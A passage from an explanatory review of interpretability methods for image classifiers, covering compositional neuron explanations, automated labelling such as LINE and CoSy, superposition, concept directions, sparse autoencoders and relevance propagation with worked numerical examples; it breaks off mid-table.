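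Longer formulas can raise the score without making the description more meaningful, so Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen channels. They judged 69% to be meaningful and 31% to be polysemantic. Some of the meaningful ones looked arbitrary at first, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which turned out to describe vertical rails, a concept Broden has no label for.

They also found that the scene classifier was more accurate on images where its better-explained channels were active (a correlation of 0.31). A network that judges whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate when its better-explained units were active (a correlation of −0.60). Its units with the clearest formulas responded to crude cues, such as whether the word "man" appeared in only one of the sentences. A unit that is easy to describe may therefore make the network less accurate.

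Beam search can miss the best formula, because the best long formula may extend a short one that the search has already dropped. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) calculate an upper limit on the score each partial formula could still reach, which lets them discard most formulas without testing them and still find the best. Where labels overlap, 10–40% of the earlier beam-search formulas were not the best available.

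### Below the top of the range

All these formulas describe the highest 0.5% of a channel's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sorted each channel's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a formula of up to three labels for each range. They again used the last layer of a ResNet-18.

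In the weakest activation range, 93% of 128 sampled channels got vague formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", compared with 37% in the second range and close to zero in the top three. Untrained networks produced the same formulas, so they probably mean that the search found nothing. Moderate activations therefore often match concepts, but not always the same ones as the strongest activations. One channel matched streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose, while another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

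The researchers judged that about 85% of channels responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found at the top of the range. Such judgements are subjective, and the five ranges depend on the clustering method. Even so, the gap is large enough that a label based on a unit's strongest activations shouldn't be taken as a description of the whole unit.

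### Written descriptions

Several later methods describe units without labelled pixels. MILAN, from 2022, is a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of units' top examples. CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, uses CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, to find which entry in a long list of words best fits the images that excite a unit. INVERT, also from 2023, requires labels for which images contain a concept, but not for where it appears. It picks the concept for which the unit's activation best separates images that contain it from images that don't.

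MAIA, from 2024, is a language-model agent that can process images and runs its own experiments on a unit. It can select images from a data set, generate new ones and edit them to test a hypothesis. OpenMAIA, from 2025, does the same with openly available models.

LINE, from April 2026, uses a simpler loop. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, combine a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with an image generator, and need only the unit's activations:

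1. Start a scoreboard with ten ImageNet class names, five that score highest for the unit and five chosen at random.
2. Have the language model read the scoreboard and propose a new concept.
3. Generate five images of that concept, with varied camera angles and lighting.
4. Run the images through the network, and enter the unit's average activation on the scoreboard.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 ten times, then ask for one concept that sums up the top three, and score that as well.

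The highest-scoring concept becomes the label. For one unit in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the best starting labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model first proposed "parallel bars" (0.35) and "flat surface" (0.11). In the third round it proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. The remaining rounds produced nothing better, and the summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

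Pool tables have little to do with weightlifting, so the unit may well be polysemantic. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to follow the highest-scoring theme and neglect others.

### Scoring a description

A free-form description such as "weightlifting" may have no matching label in any data set, so Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generate images from the description. They run these and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network and compare the unit's activations using two measures. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one generated image and one photograph, in which the generated image activates the unit more strongly. MAD is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations for the photographs.

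If three photographs give activations of 1, 2 and 3, and two generated images give 2.5 and 4, the generated image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs. AUC is therefore 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The generated images average 3.25 and the photographs average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 for the photographs. MAD is the difference between the averages divided by that standard deviation, or 1.25.

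Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output units, whose correct labels are known. Across four networks, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98–0.99, while random class names averaged 0.44–0.49. For hidden units near the output of six networks, CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 0.78–0.95 and INVERT's averaged 0.73–0.96. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN's descriptions averaged 0.44–0.65. Some of them, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are hard to turn into pictures, so its low scores may be partly due to the image generator. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers.

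Generated images have a more basic weakness as a test. If the description of the pet unit is "dog", every generated image shows a dog, the unit responds to all of them, and the description gets an excellent score although it leaves out cats. Judging by top examples has the opposite fault. For the six animal photographs, Oikarinen and colleagues compare both with the overlap score, here calculated on whole images:

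| Description | Active images that fit it | Fitting images that are active | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |

Only the overlap score singles out "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for scoring methods. One removes a random half of a unit's correct labels, and the other adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones. A sound score should fall in both tests. Five of the 18 methods passed: the overlap score, correlation, cosine similarity and two others that combine both columns of the table. CoSy's two scores often didn't fall when labels were missing, so they favour descriptions that are too narrow. The methods that failed did so mostly on units that are rarely active.

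Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore tested LINE both ways. For the correlation, they used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to score how well each photograph in a data set fits the description, and compared these scores with the unit's activations. The table gives averages over 100 units in each of six networks. Describe-and-Dissect is a 2025 method that captions parts of the top examples and summarises the captions with a language model.

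| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, best starting label only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE is clearly ahead on generated images, which it also optimises. Some of its lead over CLIP-Dissect comes from the set-up, because CLIP-Dissect was limited to 20,000 common English words, without the ImageNet class names that LINE starts from. When Kopf and colleagues included those names, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 on one of the same networks, compared with 0.87 here.

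The lead mostly disappears on correlation. A bug in the code for Describe-and-Dissect affected its results on the two vision transformers, but on the four convolutional networks its average correlation was 0.058 and LINE's was 0.056. More importantly, all of these correlations are tiny. A correlation of around 0.05 means that the description accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the unit's activation across the data set. SigLIP's crude measure of fit must explain some of the shortfall. But the newest descriptions, which do well on images made to illustrate them, still predict a unit's activation on ordinary photographs very poorly.

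### Concepts outside the vocabulary

The main objection to matching units with labels is that the search can find only concepts in its vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Network Dissection would miss a unit for the corner of a room, which has no label in Broden, and might miss one for the legs of wooden stools, which overlap too little with "chair". A low score can therefore mean either that the unit has no clear concept or that nobody labelled the right one.

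La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replace the human labels with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels showing any concept the user types in. This loses little accuracy. For a scene classifier, the average overlap in the strongest range of activations was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with human ones. However, the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their labels in that range. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others were mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

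The advantage is greatest where no suitable labels exist. La Rosa and Gilpin first studied a bird species classifier using human-labelled photographs of everyday scenes. The best matches included "pool table" and "car", which do not help explain how a network tells birds apart. The segmentation model let them use photographs of birds and a list of species, colours and body parts instead. The overlap in the strongest range rose from 0.052 to 0.077. In a study with 100 participants, the average rating for relevance to the task rose from 1.51 to 4.30 out of 5.

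Someone still has to supply the list of concepts. One channel in the scene classifier was labelled "trade name", and the researchers added missing concepts such as "shop" only after looking at the images, which raised the score. The search can't come up with good concepts, though it can reject bad ones, since a concept that overlaps less won't enter the formula.

LINE automates the suggestions. On average, 25% of its winning labels were not in the starting vocabulary, which gives the objection some support because a fixed list would have missed them. But the new labels helped little on ordinary photographs, where ten rounds of proposals raised the average correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047 (see the table above). The starting labels also limit the search. For a unit that responded to graduation attire, none of the starting labels was related, and LINE never found the concept.

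Even an unlimited vocabulary contains only concepts that a language model can describe and an image generator can draw, so Zaigrajew and colleagues expect problems with medical and satellite images.

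## Concepts spread over many units

Single units may be the wrong parts to study, because some are polysemantic, such as the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. *Feature Visualization* therefore describes a layer by its activation space, in which each unit is an axis and each possible list of the layer's activations is a point. A concept can then be a direction between the axes, which is a weighted combination of units.

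Some combinations of units have an obvious meaning. An image that excited both a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit showed a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions also often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units, which fits the rotation experiment in the previous section. In 2017, nobody had a good way to pick out the meaningful directions.

### Three concepts in two units

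Suppose a layer has two units and represents a cat with activations (1, 0), a boat with (0, 1) and a car with (0.7, 0.7). Unit 1 is active for both cats and cars, although the inputs that activate it most would all be cats.

The next layer can still distinguish cats, boats and cars. To detect cars, it can add the two activations, subtract 1.2 and replace negative results with zero, which gives 0.2 for a car and 0 for a cat or a boat. To detect cats, it can subtract unit 2 from unit 1 and again replace negative results with zero, which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for the others. But a cat on a boat produces (1, 1), which raises the car detector's output to 0.8 and lowers the cat detector's to 0. The arrangement works only if cats and boats rarely appear in the same picture.

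Superposition means storing more concepts than there are units. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) explain that a network might do this because most concepts are absent from most images, so concepts that rarely occur together can share a unit.

Superposition makes units polysemantic, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes. In one, the concepts lie at right angles to each other but not along the axes. For example, a layer could store a cat as (0.7, 0.7) and a boat as (0.7, −0.7). Unit 1 responds to both, although there are only two concepts and neither interferes with detecting the other.

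*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, November 2026) reported polysemantic units in image classifiers whose design rules out superposition in the last hidden layer. Each class score is the sum of up to five units, with no weights that could separate concepts sharing a unit. The researchers trained such a classifier on a mixture of bird and car photographs, and many units contributed to both bird and car classes. For each unit, they grouped the images that activated it according to which earlier parts of the network were active. The groups separated birds from cars perfectly, although the method had no information about which classes were birds.

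Splitting the units also improved a classifier trained on ImageNet. The researchers had it list candidate classes for each photograph, with a guarantee that the list would include the correct class 88% of the time. After the split, the lists needed to be only 66% as long. This is good evidence that the units had mixed several things, because splitting a unit that detects only one thing would help little.

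Some apparent mixtures of concepts may be single patterns that people fail to recognise. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite Nick Cammarata's argument that this is often the case. They treat polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary.

### Finding the directions

If the user already has a concept in mind, a classifier can find a direction for it. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs a set of images that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of other images for comparison. The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations $a$ of one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the sets. Its score is $w \cdot a + b$, and the weights $w$, scaled to length 1, give the concept direction:

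$v = \dfrac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$

TCAV then tests whether the concept affects a class, such as "zebra". If $h$ is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations, the sensitivity for an image $x$ is

$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$

which is how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move in direction $v$. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. Any two sets of images yield some direction, so users compare the result with directions obtained from random sets.

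A direction that detects a concept well may differ from the direction in which the network stores it. In the two-unit layer, separating cats from boats and cars with the widest possible margin gives weights in the ratio 0.3 to −0.7, although the layer stores a cat as (1, 0). The negative weight offsets unit 1's response to cars.

Matrix factorisation needs no examples of a named concept. CRAFT, from 2023, starts with photographs of one class and cuts them into pieces. It puts the activations for the pieces into a table $X$, with one row per piece and one column per unit, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is as close as possible to $X$:

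$\min_{U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0} \lVert X - UV \rVert^2$

Each row of $V$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one piece. Because neither table contains negative numbers, the concepts cannot cancel each other, which tends to yield recognisable parts such as an ear or a wheel. The user chooses the number of concepts and names each one from the pieces that contain the most of it. Earlier, ACE (2019) grouped image segments with similar activations, and ICE (2021) used non-negative factorisation.

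In the two-unit layer, factorisation into two parts gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). These parts reproduce every activation exactly, but they represent a car as 0.7 of a cat plus 0.7 of a boat, so the car does not appear as a separate concept.

A sparse autoencoder can have far more dictionary entries than the layer has units, but its training penalises using many of them at once. It calculates the activity $f$ of every entry from the layer's activations, then tries to rebuild those activations from $f$:

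$f = \max(0,\; E(a - b) + c)$

$\hat{a} = Df + b$

Here $E$ and $D$ are tables of learned weights, and $b$ and $c$ are learned constants. Each column of $D$ is a dictionary entry, meaning one direction, usually of length 1. Training minimises

$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$

where the first term is the error in rebuilding the activations and the second is the penalty on active entries. In the two-unit layer, describing a car as part cat and part boat adds 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 to the sum in the penalty. An entry that points straight at the car does the same job for 0.99, so the penalty favours giving the car its own entry. A common variant called top-k drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active entries for each input.

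| Method | What the user supplies | What it can find unasked |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Examples of a named concept, and other images | Nothing |
| CRAFT | Images of one class, and the number of parts | Parts that recur in those images |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled images, the number of entries, and $\lambda$ or $k$ | Patterns that recur anywhere in the images |

Both CRAFT and sparse autoencoders leave it to the user to name what they find.

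### Rediscovering known concepts

A concept that nobody knew about has no existing labels to check it against. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether autoencoders rediscover concepts that people had already labelled, in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They mainly studied DINOv3, a large vision transformer that learned from images without labels. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 entries on its activations for 100 million ImageNet patches. They used labels only at the end, taking them from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people had marked the objects.

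For each ADE20K class, the researchers picked the entry whose activity best predicted whether a patch belonged to the class. They then calculated its average precision, which is 1 if the entry is more active on every patch of the class than on any patch outside it. Coverage is the share of classes whose best entry had an average precision of at least 0.3. Purity is the share of the entry's 16 most active patches that belong to the class.

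The table compares the autoencoders with three older methods. K-means sorts patches into clusters, PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, and semi-non-negative factorisation resembles CRAFT's method but allows negative numbers in the directions.

| Method | Average precision | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.03 | 3% | 0.80 |
| PCA | 0.09 | 8% | 0.61 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.09 | 8% | 0.70 |
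| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.22 | 26% | 0.75 |
| Best sparse autoencoder | 0.39 | 58% | 0.79 |

K-means had the purest top patches but missed nearly every class, which is another reason not to judge by top examples alone. Part of the autoencoders' lead over PCA may come from having 16,384 candidates for each class, compared with PCA's 256. That can't explain their lead over k-means, which had just as many clusters. But even the best autoencoder had no matching entry for 42% of the classes, although the threshold for a match was fairly lenient.

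The result also depends heavily on the network. The best type of autoencoder covered only 9% of the classes when the researchers trained it on activations from Perception Encoder, which, like CLIP, learned to match images with text. They suggest that training on images alone produces activations that are easier to decompose. The comparison covers only two models, but it gives a reason not to assume that results for DINOv3 hold for CLIP and similar models.

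Beattie and colleagues next trained autoencoders on 56,300 photographs of fish and compared the entries with labels for ten body parts. Seven parts had an entry that met the threshold. Parts that covered many patches, and so gave the autoencoder more examples, had better entries than rare parts did.

The last experiment came closest to real research. The butterflies *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* mimic each other so closely that their local forms can look almost identical. The researchers trained autoencoders on 24,800 *Heliconius* images and ranked the entries by how well each one separated two mimics:

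$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\left|\dfrac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$

The fraction $U/(n_1 n_2)$ is the AUC from the previous section, computed here over pairs with one image of each mimic. An AUC of 0.9 or 0.1 gives a selectivity of 0.8, and a selectivity of 1 means perfect separation.

A co-author who specialises in these butterflies examined the five highest-ranked entries for each of three pairs of mimics. Between 60% and 100% of them matched traits that biologists already use to tell the mimics apart. Each pair's top entry matched such a trait: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the hindwing rays, and the position of a red patch on the forewing. One image that seemed out of place turned out to show a mislabelled specimen.

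The ranking needed only the butterflies' names, not labels for wing traits, so it can help find traits that nobody specified in advance. It has not yet led to the discovery of a new trait, which Beattie and colleagues leave for future work. An expert must still recognise the trait, and the expert in this test already knew the accepted traits.

A concept may need more than one entry. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single entry of a basic autoencoder can separate a concept exactly only if a flat boundary in activation space separates all the concept's examples from everything else. If other concepts surround it, separating it requires several entries, each excluding some of the neighbours.

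They tested this on DINOv3 activations for ten ImageNet classes, using F1, a score that is 1 when an entry is active on exactly the images of a class. For the tench, a kind of fish, the best single entry of one basic autoencoder scored 0.45. Requiring five entries to be active together raised this to 0.77. Such combinations helped less with top-k autoencoders, where a single entry gave the best result for 12 of 15 concepts (the ten classes and five kinds of review text). Whether a concept seems to occupy one entry or several therefore depends partly on the type of autoencoder.

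### How far to trust the dictionary

In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. This suggests that the entries are not the network's own concepts, because those should reappear whenever an autoencoder is trained on the same activations. Factorisation also varies between runs. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated a non-negative factorisation of the same network from different starting points and found a median agreement between matched parts of 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

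The size of the dictionary also matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 entries, all trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2. They copied entries one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An entry that reduced the error in rebuilding the activations contained information that the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that increased the error mostly duplicated something already there. The larger dictionaries contained entries of both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

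Larger dictionaries also split broad concepts into narrower ones and combine simple concepts into compound ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six entries, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one entry is active at a time.

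The sparsity penalty encourages this. In the two-unit layer, a cat on a boat adds 2 to the sum in the penalty if the cat and the boat have separate entries, but only 1.41 if "cat on a boat" has its own entry. The same penalty that led to an entry for the car would therefore also favour an entry for a coincidence, if it were common enough.

Leask and colleagues split compound entries into simpler ones by training a second autoencoder on the entries of the first. An entry for Einstein, for instance, broke down into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and others. They conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and recommend trying several to see which suits the task.

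Another response is to train an autoencoder with a nested dictionary, which must reconstruct the activations from its first few entries alone and also from progressively larger groups of entries. This encourages the early entries to stay general. When Beattie and colleagues trained their basic autoencoder this way, coverage of the ADE20K classes rose from 26% to 41%, and adding top-k raised it to 58%. These results show that nesting helps to match familiar object classes, but not that it finds a uniquely correct dictionary.

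Some concepts, such as temperature, age and colour, vary continuously, and a network may store them along a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026) examined such curves in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Each autoencoder entry covered a stretch of a curve, often overlapping with others. For calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others responded to the decade, but none represented the year itself.

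Bhalla and colleagues argue that this may also explain why separate training runs disagree. Suppose two units store hue as a position on a circle, and an autoencoder has three dictionary entries to cover the circle. One run might place them at red, green and blue, and another at yellow, cyan and magenta. Both dictionaries rebuild the hues equally well, so the difference between them is not evidence about the network. The argument is convincing for continuous concepts but does not obviously apply to concepts that are either present or absent.

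They address this by interpreting groups of entries that are active together, or exclude each other, more than their individual frequencies would explain. They found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call the approach a workaround because many entries respond to several things, which makes the groups less distinct.

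The tests by Leask and by Bhalla used only language models. *Thinking in Silico*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution with the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes similar work on images, in which a rabbit takes up a few dimensions, with its ears and face in different places within them. This is weaker evidence than the experiments above because it is a company's account of its own method.

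### Do separately trained networks learn the same concepts?

Two networks could learn the same concepts and still have no matching units. If a second network stored a car as (1, 0) and a cat as (0.7, 0.7), its unit 1 would respond to the same two things as before but in different proportions. Longon and colleagues calculated that if every unit in one network represents a single concept and every unit in the other mixes $n$ concepts equally, even the best-matching units have a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three concepts.

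Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of identical networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. Using 50,000 images, they compared how well units matched across each pair with how well autoencoder entries did. The entries matched better than the units in a deep layer of ResNet-50 and in both layers they tested of a vision transformer, which suggests that the networks shared more concepts than comparing their units would show. But the entries matched worse in a middle layer of ResNet-50, perhaps because the units there were already fairly simple and the autoencoder mainly added errors. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder might create similarities that were not in the networks.

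Networks trained in different ways are harder to compare. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of agreement: whether the entries for one network can be used to rebuild another's activations, and whether the individual entries match. They trained autoencoders on an ordinary vision transformer, DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) and SigLIP.

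Training the autoencoders for the first kind of agreement gave a score of 0.73 for rebuilding but only 0.22 for matching entries. Training for both kinds, with two networks seeing the same image in only 1% of cases, kept the rebuilding score at 0.73 and raised the matching score to 0.80. In a separate test, people found it easier to pair up high-scoring entries. These results show that a common dictionary can describe these networks, but not that the networks would yield the same dictionary independently, because the training rewarded agreement.

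Mahner and colleagues avoided that problem by decomposing 162 vision models separately. They showed each model 22,248 photographs of objects and calculated how similar its activations were for every pair of photographs. They factorised each table of similarities $S$ as $S \approx WW^{\top}$, where the columns of $W$ are 50 non-negative dimensions. Each column lists how strongly every photograph belongs to that dimension, so dimensions from different models can be compared directly. They matched the dimensions one to one between models and gave each a universality score, which is its average agreement with its partners in the other models, adjusted so that 0 is chance.

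The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single model agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions reached only 64% of that ceiling. Most of these shared dimensions represented kinds of objects, such as animals or food, while human raters found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared ones. Untrained networks scored close to 0, so the agreement comes from training and not from the photographs alone.

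No single design choice explained the agreement. Size and accuracy made no reliable difference, and convolutional networks and transformers trained on the same ImageNet task did not differ significantly. The training task did seem to matter in one comparison of ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images, where those that learned to recognise objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those that learned geometric tasks.

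Networks therefore share only part of what they learn. The dimensions found in only one model contributed about as much to its table of similarities as the shared dimensions did. Some of these model-specific dimensions may contain further shared concepts, because this kind of factorisation, like the one that missed the car in the two-unit layer, cannot recover concepts stored in superposition.

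## Relevance propagation through hidden units

A dictionary of concepts describes what a layer can represent, but it doesn't show which concepts led to a particular prediction. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) divides the score of one prediction among the parts of the network that produced it. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to explain predictions in terms of pixels. LRP starts at the output and passes the score backwards, layer by layer, giving a share to every hidden unit and finally to every pixel. The hidden units' shares make LRP useful for studying concepts, though most users look only at the pixels.

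### Passing a score backwards

Suppose unit $j$ adds up contributions from the units $i$ in the layer before it. Each contribution is an activation times a weight:

$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$

If unit $j$ has already received relevance $R_j$ from the layer above, the basic rule passes it on in proportion to the contributions:

$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$

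Unit $i$ usually feeds several units, so its relevance is the sum of what they send back, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. The fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to 1, so unit $j$ passes on exactly the relevance it received. The relevances in every layer therefore add up to the output score, a property called conservation.

A small network without biases shows how the rule works. Its hidden units are $h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, and its output is $2h_1 - h_2$. For the inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$:

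1. The hidden activations are $h_1$ = 3 and $h_2$ = 1, and the output is 6 − 1 = 5.
2. The two contributions to the output are 6 and −1, so these are also the relevances of $h_1$ and $h_2$.
3. $h_1$ is the sum of 2 and 1. It passes two thirds of its relevance to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$, which gives 4 and 2.
4. $h_2$ is the sum of 2 and −1. Its fractions are 2 and −1, so its relevance of −1 becomes −2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.
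5. In total, $x_1$ receives 4 − 2 = 2 and $x_2$ receives 2 + 1 = 3.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $h_1$ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Through $h_2$ | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The bottom row shows the ordinary LRP result. It gives $x_1$ a modest positive relevance but does not show that $x_1$ raises the output through $h_1$ and lowers it through $h_2$. It also ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$, although $h_1$, which produced most of the output, depended twice as much on $x_1$ as on $x_2$.

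*When Explanations Lie* (2019) notes that in networks with only linear layers, max-pooling and units that replace negative totals with zero, the basic rule gives each input a relevance equal to its value times the gradient of the output with respect to that input. For inputs close to (2, 1), the output of the small network is $x_1 + 3x_2$, so the gradient is (1, 3) and the relevances are 2 and 3. Similarly, the relevance of a hidden unit is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which for $h_1$ is $3 \times 2 = 6$. A unit must therefore be active and affect the output to have any relevance. The idle unit C from the first section was active but had outgoing weights of zero, so it would have none.

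### Epsilon, gamma and z-plus

The basic rule divides by $z_j$, so it is unstable when large contributions almost cancel. With $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1.99$, $h_2$ is 0.01 and its relevance is −0.01. But the fractions for its two inputs are 200 and −199, so it passes −2 to $x_1$ and 1.99 to $x_2$. The total relevances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are then 2 and 5.97. If $x_2$ rises to 2.01, $h_2$ switches off and these totals change to 4 and 4.02, although the output only rises from 7.97 to 8.02.

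The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, $h_2$ passes on only −0.18 and 0.18. But a little relevance disappears at each step, so conservation holds only approximately.

The gamma rule favours positive contributions. Before calculating the contributions, it replaces every weight $w$ with $w + \gamma \max(0, w)$. The larger $\gamma$ is, the less the negative contributions count. The z-plus rule ignores them entirely. The table compares the rules for the original inputs, 2 and 1.

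| Rule | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gamma, with $\gamma$ = 1 | 5.45 | −0.45 | 3.03 | 1.97 |
| Z-plus | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

All three rules conserve the output of 5, but they rank the inputs differently. The z-plus rule assigns no relevance to $h_2$, although $h_2$ lowered the output.

### Following one hidden unit

Achtibat and colleagues developed Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) to recover the separate rows of the table. CRP is LRP with a mask. When the backward pass reaches a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of the chosen units and sets the rest to zero:

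$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j R_j$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if the user has chosen unit $j$ and 0 otherwise. In layers where the user has chosen no units, every $m_j$ is 1. Choosing $h_1$ gives the first row, (4, 2), and choosing $h_2$ gives the second, (−2, 1). If the user chooses units in several layers, only the relevance that passes through a chosen unit in each of those layers reaches the input.

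In a convolutional network, the mask usually keeps one channel at all positions. The resulting heat map shows which parts of the input contributed to this prediction through that channel. Because of conservation, the values in the heat map add up to the channel's relevance. Each map takes one backward pass, so a user can rank the channels of a layer by relevance and make maps for the top few.

Stopping the backward pass early shows how a channel depends on channels in earlier layers. For example, one late channel in VGG-16 seemed to respond to animals on branches. When the network classified a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, this channel depended on earlier channels that responded to features such as horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces and colourful feathers.

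A heat map shows where in an image a channel's evidence lies, but not what the channel responds to. Users usually work that out from the images that activate the channel most, but a channel can be very active on an image without affecting the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues therefore choose the images on which the channel is most relevant to the prediction, a method they call Relevance Maximisation (RelMax).

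The two choices can rank inputs differently. Suppose the output of the small network were $\max(0,\, h_1 - 4h_2)$. With inputs of 2 and 1, $h_1$ is 3 and $h_2$ is 1, so the output is 0 and $h_1$ has no relevance. With inputs of 1 and 1, $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 0, so $h_1$ produces the whole output. Ranking by activation therefore puts the first pair of inputs on top, while RelMax puts the second on top.

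Relevance also depends on which output the user is explaining, so one unit can have a different set of examples for each class. This helps with polysemantic units, because a unit's unrelated uses may fall into different classes.

### What CRP found in image classifiers

In the CRP paper, Achtibat and colleagues analysed a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker. The ordinary LRP map highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. This did little to explain the classification, because the maps for other birds also highlighted the head or upper body. CRP split the map into channels, which the researchers named "dots", "red spot", "black eyes" and "elongated dots and stripes" based on their own interpretation of the example images. The dots on the bird's torso contributed most to the prediction, even though the ordinary map emphasised the head. The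 "red spot" channel also highlighted a red stripe in the tail feathers.

In another case, the LRP map for a version of VGG-16 highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of a photograph of a safe, where there was a watermark. The most relevant channels in that band responded to white strokes, judging by their top examples. The RelMax examples showed more specifically that the network used these channels mainly for white strokes in written characters.

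To test how much the watermark mattered, the researchers set the 20 most relevant channels in that region to zero, one after another. The channels had helped the network recognise the safe, but they weren't decisive, because it could also rely on other features. The result comes from one photograph, so it doesn't show how the network would treat other watermarked images.

The researchers then looked for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, had high relevance. The classes included whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, and many of their ImageNet photographs had similar watermarks, some of them hard to see. The network had evidently learned to associate white lettering with these classes. But it also used channel 361 to detect the whiskers of pumas and spiders' webs, which are legitimate clues. Removing the channel would correct some classes but might damage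 others, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting classes individually.

The third case shows most clearly what relevance adds to activation. Four channels in the last convolutional layer of the same kind of network all responded to buttons or keys, and their activation maps for a given photograph looked partly alike. Their relevances were very different:

| Channel | What its examples show | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
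|---|---|---|---|
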